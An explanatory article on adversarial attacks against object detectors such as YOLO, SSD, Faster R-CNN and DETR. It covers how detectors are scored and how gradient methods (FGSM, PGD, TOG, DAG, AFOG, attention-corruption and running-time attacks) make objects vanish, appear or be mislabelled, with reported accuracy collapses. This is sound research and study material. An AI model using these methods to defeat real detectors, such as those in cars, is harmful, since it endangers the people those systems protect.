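# Object detectors under small bounded adversarial perturbations: why accurate detectors such as YOLO fail

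## What does an object detector produce, and how are its accuracy and robustness measured?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class name such as "person" or "bus" and a confidence score. An image classifier, by contrast, gives one label to the whole image. Cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to identify and locate what is in front of a camera. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once". *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first version, a single neural network that finds all objects in one pass, fast enough for live video. Other groups have since released later versions under the same name, up to YOLO26.

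An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a neural network fail. It can be too small for a person to see. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research on these perturbations has dealt with classifiers. Detectors are a more complicated target because they can fail in more ways. A detector may miss an object, report one that does not exist, mislabel an object or draw its box in the wrong place. Judging these failures requires knowing what a detector normally outputs and how researchers score that output.

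### From pixels to boxes

YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) is old, but it is among the detectors that attack researchers have used most, and its steps are easy to follow. Suppose it receives a street photograph scaled to 416 by 416 pixels. Its backbone, a stack of 53 convolutional layers first trained as an image classifier, turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids where each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region of the picture. Further layers merge coarse maps with fine ones, and the network makes its predictions on three grids of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells (*YOLOv1 to YOLOv10*, 2024). A cell of the coarsest grid covers 32 by 32 pixels and is used for large objects, while a cell of the finest covers only 8 by 8. Each cell proposes three boxes, which makes 3 × (169 + 676 + 2,704) = 10,647 candidates for one photograph, nearly all of them on road, sky or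 wall.

For every candidate the network outputs 85 numbers, if it knows 80 classes of object. Four of them, $t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h$, place the box:

$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x, \quad b_y = \sigma(t_y) + c_y, \quad b_w = p_w e^{t_w}, \quad b_h = p_h e^{t_h}$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the cell's position in the grid, $p_w$ and $p_h$ are the width and height of a preset box called an anchor, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $c_x$ is 6 on the coarsest grid and $t_x$ is 0, the box's centre lies 6.5 cells, or 208 pixels, from the left edge of the image. With an anchor 116 pixels wide and $t_w = 0.2$, the box is about 142 pixels wide.

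The fifth number is the objectness, a score between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains any object. The remaining 80 are class scores, also between 0 and 1. Each class score is independent of the others, so one box can in principle count as both a woman and a person.

The detector multiplies each box's objectness by its highest class score to get the box's confidence, and discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) gives 0.25 as the default threshold for YOLO-type detectors. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a score of 0.8 for "person" has a confidence of 0.72, so the detector keeps it. If the objectness drops to 0.3, the confidence drops to 0.24 and the person disappears from the output, even though the class score hasn't changed.

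Several candidate boxes usually remain for the same object, since neighbouring cells and different anchors all respond to it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes it as a loop that sorts the remaining boxes by confidence, moves the top one to the final list, deletes all boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the rest. The detector runs this loop separately for each class. NMS does not use the image, so it cannot detect when the top box is wrong.

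Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) write YOLOv3's loss as a weighted sum of terms for objectness, box coordinates and class scores. An attacker can target any of these terms or the whole sum.

### Other detectors, and what newer YOLO versions dropped

Like YOLO, SSD predicts boxes and classes directly from feature maps at several scales, starting from preset default boxes. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies each region and corrects its bounding box. DETR and its descendants use a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to produce a fixed-size set of predictions. Training pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, so these detectors need neither anchor boxes nor NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher,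 Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces how YOLO models have also gradually moved away from anchor boxes and NMS.

YOLOv5's loss included an objectness term, according to *YOLOv8 vs YOLOv5*, a comparison by Ultralytics, which develops both models. YOLO26 has no objectness score. Ultralytics documents YOLO26's standard output for a 640 by 640 pixel image as 8,400 candidates with 84 numbers each, four for the box and 80 for the classes. In detectors of this kind, the class score also indicates whether an object is present, and Nguyen and colleagues note that attacks meant to make objects vanish lower it directly. Such attacks therefore remain possible without a separate objectness score.

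Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *YOLOv10*, trained a detector with two output branches. One proposes many boxes per object, which gives the network plenty to learn from, and the other proposes a single box, so the detector can run without NMS. YOLO26 also has both branches. Jocher and colleagues call the NMS-free branch the default, but the current Ultralytics documentation lists the branch with NMS as the default because it scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on the standard benchmark. Some attacks work by flooding NMS with boxes. Whether a YOLO26 installation is open to them depends on which branch it is set to use, which can't be determined from the version number.

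### Scoring the boxes

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{area}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A \cup B)}$$

If a predicted box is the same size as a true box of 100 by 100 pixels but lies 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, which allows a shift of up to a third of the box's width, but as wrong at a threshold of 0.75.

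A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and sufficiently overlaps a true box not already matched to a more confident detection. Any other detection is a false positive, including a second box on an object already found. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Both depend on the confidence threshold, and raising it tends to increase precision and reduce recall.

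Average precision (AP) removes the choice of threshold. Evaluators pool the detections of one class from all test images, sort them by confidence, walk down the list and compute precision and recall after each entry. They then interpolate: at each level of recall they take the best precision reached at that level or any higher one. AP is the area under the resulting curve,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\, dr,$$

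where $p(r')$ is the precision at recall $r'$. Benchmarks that read the curve off at fixed points get slightly different values.

Suppose that the test images contain four true objects and the detector returns five boxes:

| Rank by confidence | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
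| 5 | right | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The interpolated precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5. It is 0.8 from there to full recall, because the last row has higher precision than the row before it. The AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90.

If an attacker adds 20 false boxes, each with higher confidence than any real detection, the first true positive moves to rank 21. The detector still finds and correctly labels all four objects by rank 25, but precision there is only 4/25. This is the highest precision anywhere on the curve, so AP is 0.16. If the attacker instead deletes all detections except the top one, precision is perfect but recall is only a quarter, so AP is 0.25. The detector that finds every object therefore gets a lower AP than the one that misses three of the four. The first might well be better for a braking system, but it might not be for an alarm that wakes a guard at every false box. AP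 alone does not show whether the attack added false boxes or removed correct ones.

AP uses the confidences only to rank the boxes, a weakness Redmon and Farhadi complained about. If the 20 false boxes had ranked last, AP would have stayed at 0.90. It would also stay at 0.90 if an attack cut every confidence to a tenth of its value, but a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would then report nothing. Kang and Baek, for example, count detections at the working threshold of 0.25 but compute AP from all boxes down to a confidence of 0.001, which is standard practice. A detector under attack can therefore have a moderate AP even when it reports nothing at its working threshold.

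### AP50, mAP and the two datasets

AP50 is the AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, but papers compute it in two ways. Older papers usually use the single IoU threshold of 0.5. The newer convention, which came in with the COCO dataset, also averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so it rewards tightly drawn boxes. Redmon and Farhadi report that YOLOv3 scores 57.9 on COCO under the older convention and 33.0 under the newer one. They thought the newer, stricter measure was poorly justified, and cited a finding that people struggle to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye. Chow and colleagues report a mAP of 54.89% for their YOLOv3 on COCO, which almost certainly refers to the 0.5 threshold because it would be far too high under the newer convention.

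Most experiments use one of two collections of photographs in which people have drawn and labelled the true boxes. PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes) has 20 classes. Researchers commonly train on its 2007 and 2012 images together and test on the 2007 test set, as *Bag of Freebies for Training Object Detection Neural Networks* (2019) does. Chow and colleagues count 16,551 training images and 4,952 test images in this split. VOC's organisers deliberately set a low overlap threshold to allow for inaccurate boxes in their labels. MS-COCO (Common Objects in Context) has 80 classes, and the version Chow and colleagues use has 117,264 training images and 5,000 test images. COCO is also harder, and the same type of YOLOv3 that reached 83.43% on VOC reached 54.89% on COCO.

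### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An attack result means little without a limit on how far the attacker may alter the image. The limit used most here is the l-infinity budget, written $\epsilon$. If $x$ is the image and $\delta$ the perturbation, the condition is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon,$$

where $i$ runs over all pixel values. Digital images store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, with separate values for red, green and blue, and so researchers write the budget in 255ths. At $\epsilon$ = 8/255 a pixel of value 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, and the attacker may use it in full on all of them at once. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values. Brightening the whole picture by 8 levels uses up exactly the same budget as the most damaging pattern anyone can compute,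 since the budget restricts the size of the change and leaves its direction free.

The l2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, instead limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a shift of 8/255 in every value of that 640 by 640 image has an l2 norm of about 34.8. With the same l2 budget, an attacker could turn one black square of 20 by 20 pixels white and leave the rest of the image unchanged. A detector that withstands attacks bounded in one norm may therefore fail under the other. Kang and Baek test both, with l-infinity budgets of 2, 4 and 8/255 and l2 budgets of 10, 20 and 30. Patch attacks, such as printed stickers, limit the area that the attacker may cover but not the change in brightness.

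Results depend just as much on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which describe how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must either query the detector and observe its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the detector. Nguyen and colleagues add a gray-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

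Not all papers define black-box and white-box attacks the same way. Chow and colleagues call one of their attacks black-box because it adds a fixed, precomputed pattern to any image and needs no access to the detector at that moment. But they compute the pattern on the same detector they attack, so it is a white-box attack under the definition above.

### Clean mAP and attacked mAP

Researchers measure robustness by comparing clean mAP, the mean average precision on unmodified test images, with attacked mAP, the mean average precision on the same images after a stated attack with a stated budget. The difference shows how much performance the attack removed, but it can make a poor detector look robust because its clean mAP was already low. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also use effective robustness, a measure from research on classifiers. It is how far a model's attacked performance lies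 above the value predicted from its clean performance, using a curve fitted across many models. Small differences in mAP need careful interpretation because, in Kang and Baek's experiments, clean mAP at the 0.5 threshold varied by up to 0.03 between runs due to how the graphics processors carried out the arithmetic.

A more basic limitation of attacked mAP is that it depends on the attack as much as on the detector. Chow and colleagues attacked an SSD detector with a clean mAP of 79.83% on VOC, using an l-infinity budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255) for every attack. The fixed pattern reduced mAP to 46.17%. Perturbations computed separately for each image reduced it to 9.90% when designed to make objects vanish, and to 0.77% when designed to cause wrong labels. Someone who tried only the fixed pattern could have reported that the detector keeps more than half of its accuracy at this budget.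 The worst-case mAP is at least 45 points lower, and may be below 0.77%.

Every attacked mAP is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack within the same budget may exist. When several attacks are available, Nguyen and colleagues allow either the mean or the worst result as a summary. The worst result is the safer choice for judging security, since an attacker can choose the attack that works. Establishing a lower bound, below which accuracy cannot fall under any attack within the budget, requires a mathematical proof.

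## How is a perturbation found that makes a detector fail?

Attacking a detector is much like training one, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed. A training step passes an image through the network, computes the loss, and then applies the chain rule backwards from the output to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Every weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single image, Chow and colleagues write this step as

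$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x; O, W_t)}{\partial W_t}$$

where $W$ stands for the weights, $O$ for the list of true objects in the image $x$, and $\alpha$ for the step size. The same backward calculation, carried on as far as the input, gives a gradient for every pixel value. An attacker with the weights can use that gradient to change $x$ and leave $W$ alone. Each step costs about as much as a training step on one image. On a gaming graphics card, Chow and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds per image to make objects vanish from a YOLOv3 detector.

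In its simplest form the attacker's problem is a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}(x+\delta;\, O, W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,255]^n$$

The first condition is the budget, and the second keeps all $n$ values of the altered image within the range that a picture can store. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a network the size of a detector, so attackers use approximations.

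### One large step or many small ones

The oldest widely used approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as a straight line near the original image. If $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

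Each pixel value contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can choose the best change for each one separately. The best change is the full budget, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$$

The loss then rises by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Tiny contributions from more than a million pixel values add up to a large change. Random noise of the same strength does far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If all gradients had the same size, the aligned pattern would change the loss of a 640 by 640 colour image roughly 1,100 times as much as typical random noise, a factor of about the square root of the number of values. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested random noise with a budget of 8/255 on a DETR detector, and its COCO mAP, averaged over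 IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell only from 42.1 to 39.9.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly when the model is linear, but neural networks are only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response along a line through the input changes slope significantly more often in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The gradient computed at the original image can therefore be inaccurate for the perturbed image once the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size.

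The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this as the basic iterative method, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) described it as projected gradient descent (PGD), the name now in general use:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t)) \right)$$

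The projection $\Pi$ maps the image to the nearest allowed one. Under an l-infinity budget, it clips each pixel value to its permitted interval. If PGD takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image, it reduces to FGSM.

Jayasundara and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, and Chow and colleagues' settings are almost the same. Consider a pixel value that starts at 120, so it must stay between 112 and 128. With one possible sequence of gradient signs, it would change like this:

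| Step | Sign of gradient | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | + | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | + | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | + | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 6 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 7 | − | 124 | 124 |
| 8 | + | 126 | 126 |
| 9 | + | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | + | 130 | 128 |

The value reaches its limit after four steps. The later steps matter only because the gradient can change sign as the other pixels change, as it does here at step 6. A value that started at 252 would reach the other limit first, because two upward steps would take it to 254 and then 256, which is clipped to 255.

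The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel in an empty patch of sky moves by two levels per step even if its gradient is a thousand times smaller than that of a pixel on a pedestrian's coat. This makes full use of an l-infinity budget. Many versions of PGD, including the one Jayasundara and colleagues use, start from a random point within the budget instead of the original image.

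### What each part of the detector's loss controls

For an image classifier, the loss has one main job, which is to penalise the wrong label. A detector's loss has several. Chow and colleagues write YOLOv3's as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_{\text{noobj}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}$$

where the $\lambda$ factors are fixed weights. Training assigns each true object to one candidate box. Let $m_i$ be 1 if candidate $i$ has an object assigned to it and 0 if it does not, and let $C_i$ be its objectness. The two objectness terms are

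$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_i m_i \ln C_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} = -\sum_i (1-m_i) \ln (1-C_i)$$

The box term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ sums the squared errors in the position and size of the assigned boxes. The class term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}$ compares the class scores of these boxes with the true classes, using the same kind of logarithmic penalty as for objectness.

| Term | What happens when an attacker raises it |
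|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}$ | Boxes on real objects lose objectness, and the objects disappear from the output |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}}$ | Boxes on background gain objectness, and false detections appear |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ | Boxes shift or change size until they overlap the true box too little to count |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}$ | The right class score falls and wrong ones rise, so the label changes or the box's confidence drops below the threshold |

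A person detected with an objectness of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}$. When the attack lowers the objectness to 0.3, which was enough to remove the person in the earlier example, the contribution rises to 1.20.

Lowering any of these terms improves the detector's output when $O$ contains the true objects. But an attacker can replace $O$ with a false list of their choice and then lower the loss, which moves the output towards that list. Raising the loss with the true list only moves the output away from the truth.

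### Vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling

TOG, the family of attacks by Chow and colleagues, uses both options. Every member for individual images has the same update,

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi\left[ x'_t - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_{x'_t} \mathcal{L}^*(x'_t; O^*, W) \right) \right]$$

and the attacks differ in the target list $O^*$ and in whether $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the training loss or its negative. The attack stops when it has reached its goal or after ten steps.

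To make objects vanish, the attacker sets $O^*$ to the empty list and lowers the loss. No candidate is then assigned an object, so every $m_i$ is 0 and three of the four terms drop out. Apart from a constant factor, the remaining loss is $-\sum_i \ln(1-C_i)$ over all 10,647 candidates, and lowering it pushes every objectness $C_i$ towards zero. YOLOv3 computes $C_i$ by applying the logistic function to a raw score $s_i$, and the derivative of $-\ln(1-C_i)$ with respect to $s_i$ is $C_i$. The derivative for a detected person with an objectness of 0.9 is therefore 900 times that for a background box with an objectness of 0.001. The gradient concentrates on whatever the detector has found, so the attacker need not know where the objects are.

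Fabrication has two definitions. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the empty target and reverses the sign, which raises objectness everywhere and creates false boxes. The same researchers' original TOG paper instead takes the detector's own output on the clean image as the target and raises the whole loss. This also creates false boxes on the background, but it lowers the objectness of real detections. This attack is nearly identical to what the later paper calls an untargeted attack, which raises the whole loss against the true objects. Results labelled "TOG-fabrication" in the two papers may therefore come from attacks that behave quite differently.

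In the mislabelling attack, the target is the detector's own output with the labels changed, and the attacker perturbs the image to lower the loss against that target. The objectness and box terms keep the detections in place while the class term pushes their labels towards the new ones. In one example from Chow and colleagues, the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella but still labels a person in the same picture correctly. When any wrong label will do, they target either the class with the second-highest score or the one with the lowest. Targeting the lowest-scoring class reduced mAP further on every detector they tested, although the second-highest should need a smaller change.

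### Does it matter which part of the loss an attacker uses?

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared attacks on the classification loss with attacks on the box loss. They took one gradient step with a budget of 8/255 and examined the boxes before NMS, so that removing duplicates would not affect the comparison. For candidates close to a true object, they measured how often the class was right and how well the predicted box overlapped the true one. Each attack made both measures worse, even though it was computed to target only one of them.

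An attack on either classification or localization can also harm the other, which Zhang and Wang attribute to the layers the two tasks share. The class scores and coordinates come from the same feature maps, so a perturbation that corrupts those maps harms both. In normal use, non-maximum suppression (NMS) adds another link, since it uses class scores to decide which boxes to delete. However, Zhang and Wang also found that the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often pointed in different directions, so adding the losses can make them work against each other at some pixels.

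SSD has only two losses to attack because it has no separate objectness score. It treats background as one more class, so its classification loss also affects whether a box appears. YOLOv4 has an objectness score, and Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked each of its three losses separately. They used street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset and traffic-related images from COCO, with budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. They report that the objectness attack was about 45% more effective than attacks on the other losses on KITTI and about 44% more effective on COCO.

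Choi and Tian base their explanation on many adversarial examples generated for a single image. They plotted these with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat surface so that similar ones lie close together. Examples from the classification loss and the box loss formed separate groups, and those from the objectness loss partly overlapped both. Choi and Tian conclude that an objectness attack has a better chance of damaging all three outputs at once. The plot alone may not be enough to support this, because it covers only one image, which they call typical, and t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances between groups. They also concede that more samples might reveal attacks that cover both of the separate groups. In Zhang and Wang's version of the plot, the classification and box examples partly overlapped.

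Judging by the formulas, a more direct reason may be that objectness multiplies every class score, so lowering it removes a box regardless of its label or position. The objectness loss also covers the thousands of candidate boxes on the background, whereas the class loss counts only boxes with an object assigned to them. Raising the objectness loss can therefore delete real detections and create false ones in the same attack.

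### Attacking many objects at once

A perturbation for a detector has to work on many boxes simultaneously. This was the main problem for Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, whose Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) was one of the earliest attacks on detectors. DAG targets two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN. It gives each proposed region a randomly chosen wrong class and lowers

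$$\sum_{n} \left[ f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) \right]$$

where $f$ is the raw class score of proposal $t_n$, $l_n$ its correct class and $l'_n$ the wrong one. At each step the sum includes only those proposals that the network still classifies correctly. Once a proposal has the wrong label, the attack spends no more effort on it.

The proposals also depend on the image, so after the perturbation the first stage may suggest new regions that the attack did not target, and the second stage may classify these correctly. Xie and colleagues addressed this by making the first stage keep many more overlapping proposals while they computed the attack. Raising its NMS threshold from an IoU of 0.70 to 0.90 increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Any new proposal was then likely to lie within a few pixels of one that the attack had targeted.

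At each step, DAG scales the whole gradient, rather than taking its sign, so that the most affected pixel value moves by half a brightness level and all others move less. It takes up to 150 steps and does not clip the total change to a fixed limit, although the change stayed below 10 levels in the example Xie and colleagues show. They also tested whether the pattern itself mattered by randomly shuffling the finished perturbations. The shuffled versions lowered the VOC mAP of one Faster R-CNN by less than half a point, whereas the originals lowered it by over 60 points.

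Chow and colleagues describe two other attacks on two-stage detectors. RAP lowers the proposal stage's objectness scores and distorts its boxes, so the second stage receives few usable proposals. UEA trains a separate network to produce perturbations that work partly by corrupting the feature maps of the detector's backbone. RAP, UEA and DAG cannot run directly on YOLO because it has no proposal stage. TOG uses only the loss, so it works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors.

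One-stage detectors have a similar problem because their loss averages over all boxes matched to an object. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) identifies two ways this can hinder an attacker. First, the loss of a single object has no upper limit, so PGD can keep raising it long after the detector has stopped detecting that object, while other objects remain detected. Second, if nine of ten matched boxes contain people and one contains a dog, the people make up nine tenths of the loss.

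Chen and colleagues' attack caps the loss of each object. Above the cap the gradient is zero, so the attack moves on to the remaining objects, much as DAG drops proposals that it has already defeated. It then averages the losses within each class before averaging over the $K$ classes in the picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{j \in c} \left( \hat{\ell}_{\text{cls},j} + \hat{\ell}_{\text{box},j} \right)$$

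Here $n_c$ is the number of matched boxes in class $c$, and the hats mark capped losses. The dog now accounts for half of the total. In the paper's example images, the class-weighted attack suppresses some detections that ordinary PGD leaves in place. The attack was developed mainly to produce better images for adversarial training.

### Recent attacks on detection transformers

PGD also applies to detection transformers, which have neither a proposal stage nor a dense grid of objectness scores, because it needs only a loss and a gradient. Recent work has tried to improve on PGD by changing how the attack distributes the perturbation or which loss it uses.

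AFOG, from Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, which appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, changes the distribution. It multiplies the perturbation $P$ pixel by pixel with a second map $A$:

$$x' = \Pi(x + A \odot P)$$

Yahn and colleagues call $A$ an attention map, but it is part of the attack and separate from the transformer's attention. Its values all start at 1, and at each of ten steps the attack updates $P$ with the sign of the gradient and $A$ with the rescaled gradient. $A$ therefore keeps some of the information about the gradient's size that the sign discards. A multiplier above 1 makes a pixel reach its limit sooner, and one below 1 slows it down.

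The loss combines box and class errors, measured against the detector's own output on the clean image, so the attacker needs no labelled data. The paper's pseudocode subtracts the gradients, but its equations add them, which fits its description of the attack as maximising the loss. A vanishing variant, like TOG's, uses an empty target. The fabrication variant builds its target by setting the scores of all the detector's low-confidence guesses to 1, then moves the output towards that target.

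In Yahn and colleagues' examples, the map first highlights the main objects and then spreads to their surroundings, including the sky above a boat. Removing the map weakened the attack by an average of 15% across twelve transformers, measured by attacked mAP. The map helps, but PGD itself does most of the damage. The map can also highlight the wrong area. In one failed attack, it barely highlighted a fire hydrant, and the detector still found the hydrant afterwards.

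Jayasundara and colleagues, in a preprint from August 2026, change the loss instead. In a detection transformer, the backbone turns the image into a grid of feature vectors called tokens, and an encoder then lets each token draw information from others. For every token it computes a row of raw scores $z_s$, one for each token $s$ in the image, and converts them into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_r e^{z_r}}$$

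The token's new content is a weighted average of information from all tokens. If an image had three tokens with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so nearly all of the new content would come from the first token.

The attack selects the tokens that lie inside detected boxes and, for each one, sets a corrupted version of its scores as the target. PGD then searches for a perturbation that minimizes the squared error between the actual scores and the target. Dispersion, one of four kinds of target, sets all scores equal, so each of the three tokens would get a weight of one third. Re-ranking reverses the order of the scores, which would become 0, 3 and 4, with weights of about 0.01, 0.27 and 0.72. Of the other two, one shuffles the scores, and the other moves the peak to the token that had mattered least and flattens the rest.

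This loss does not refer to boxes or classes, but with the same budget and number of steps, dispersion reduced DETR's COCO mAP to 0.97, compared with 4.1 for AFOG. The attack uses the raw scores because gradients become much weaker when they pass through the conversion to weights. It also applies to newer transformers in which each token draws on only a few sampled points, since those models still use weights that add up to 1.

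Jayasundara and colleagues conclude from the success of all four targets that the weakness lies in the attention itself, but their experiments don't quite establish this. The perturbation is added to the image, before the backbone, so it can change the attention scores only by changing the tokens, from which the encoder also computes the content it passes on. Detection may therefore fail because the attention falls on the wrong places, because the features are corrupted, or both. Their control, random noise, has little effect on either the attention or the features, so comparing against it doesn't separate these explanations. A better test would combine the corrupted attention weights with features from the clean image.

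### Attacks on running time

An attacker may also want to make the detector slow. NMS compares boxes in pairs, and $N$ boxes of one class require up to $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons. Twenty boxes need at most 190, but if all 8,400 candidates of a recent YOLO model passed the confidence threshold as the same class, the number could reach about 35 million. A running-time attack therefore uses PGD to raise the confidence of as many candidates as possible, preferably in one class, because NMS processes each class separately. It can also shrink the boxes or move them apart, since NMS deletes overlapping boxes early and each deletion reduces the number of later comparisons. The attacker can add a loss term that preserves the real detections, so the detector still finds every object but reports it late, which could cause harm in a moving car. Limiting the number of boxes that enter NMS limits the delay,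 but false boxes may then displace real ones.

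## How far does accuracy fall, and in what way?

An undefended detector loses nearly all of its accuracy when an attacker has its weights and can change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. It typically keeps less than 5 points of mAP, and some detectors lose just as much when the limit is 4. The output of an attacked detector depends on the attack and, in at least one case, also on the detector.

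### Results on undefended detectors

Chow and colleagues tested YOLOv3 with their usual perturbation budget of 0.031, or 7.9/255. Their ten-step vanishing attack reduced mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 83.43 to 0.31 on VOC and from 54.89 to 0.51 on COCO. On VOC, it reduced the mAP of a second YOLOv3, with the lighter MobileNet backbone, from 72.51 to 0.58. For this second model, the attacks computed for individual images brought the average precision of all 20 VOC classes close to zero.

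SSD resisted the vanishing attack better, possibly because it has no separate objectness score for the attacker to lower. It kept 5.58 points on VOC with 300 by 300 pixel input images and 9.90 with 512 by 512 images, but the mislabelling attack reduced both versions to below 0.8 points.

Later studies cover more recent designs. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked three detectors on COCO with a budget of only 4/255. They ran PGD for 20 steps with a step size of a quarter of the budget, which did the most damage of the four sizes they tried. AP50 fell from 62.2 to 0.1 for Faster R-CNN, from 60.9 to 1.4 for FCOS (a one-stage detector without anchor boxes), and from 61.9 to 0.2 for DN-DETR (a variant of DETR that trains faster).

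The table lists these results with others from white-box attacks on undefended detectors. An IoU of "0.5–0.95" means the average over ten thresholds.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Steps | IoU | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Attack and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | VOC | 7.9/255 | 10 | 0.5 | 83.43 | 0.31 | Vanishing, Chow and colleagues |
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 7.9/255 | 10 | 0.5 | 54.89 | 0.51 | Vanishing, Chow and colleagues |
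| SSD512 | VOC | 7.9/255 | 10 | 0.5 | 79.83 | 9.90 | Vanishing, Chow and colleagues |
| SSD512 | VOC | 7.9/255 | 10 | 0.5 | 79.83 | 0.77 | Mislabelling, Chow and colleagues |
| SSD300 | VOC | 8/255 | 20 | 0.5 | 76.2 | 1.3 | Class loss, Li and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC | 8/255 | 20 | 0.5 | 80.4 | 0.1 | Class loss, Li and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 4/255 | 20 | 0.5 | 62.2 | 0.1 | Class loss, Li and colleagues |
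| FCOS | COCO | 4/255 | 20 | 0.5 | 60.9 | 1.4 | Class loss, Li and colleagues |
| DN-DETR | COCO | 4/255 | 20 | 0.5 | 61.9 | 0.2 | Class loss, Li and colleagues |
| ViTDet | COCO | 7.9/255 | 10 | 0.5–0.95 | 54.9 | 0.9 | Vanishing, Yahn and colleagues |
| EVA | COCO | 7.9/255 | 10 | 0.5–0.95 | 62.1 | 4.1 | Vanishing, Yahn and colleagues |
| DETA | COCO | 7.9/255 | 10 | 0.5–0.95 | 62.9 | 3.7 | Vanishing, Yahn and colleagues |
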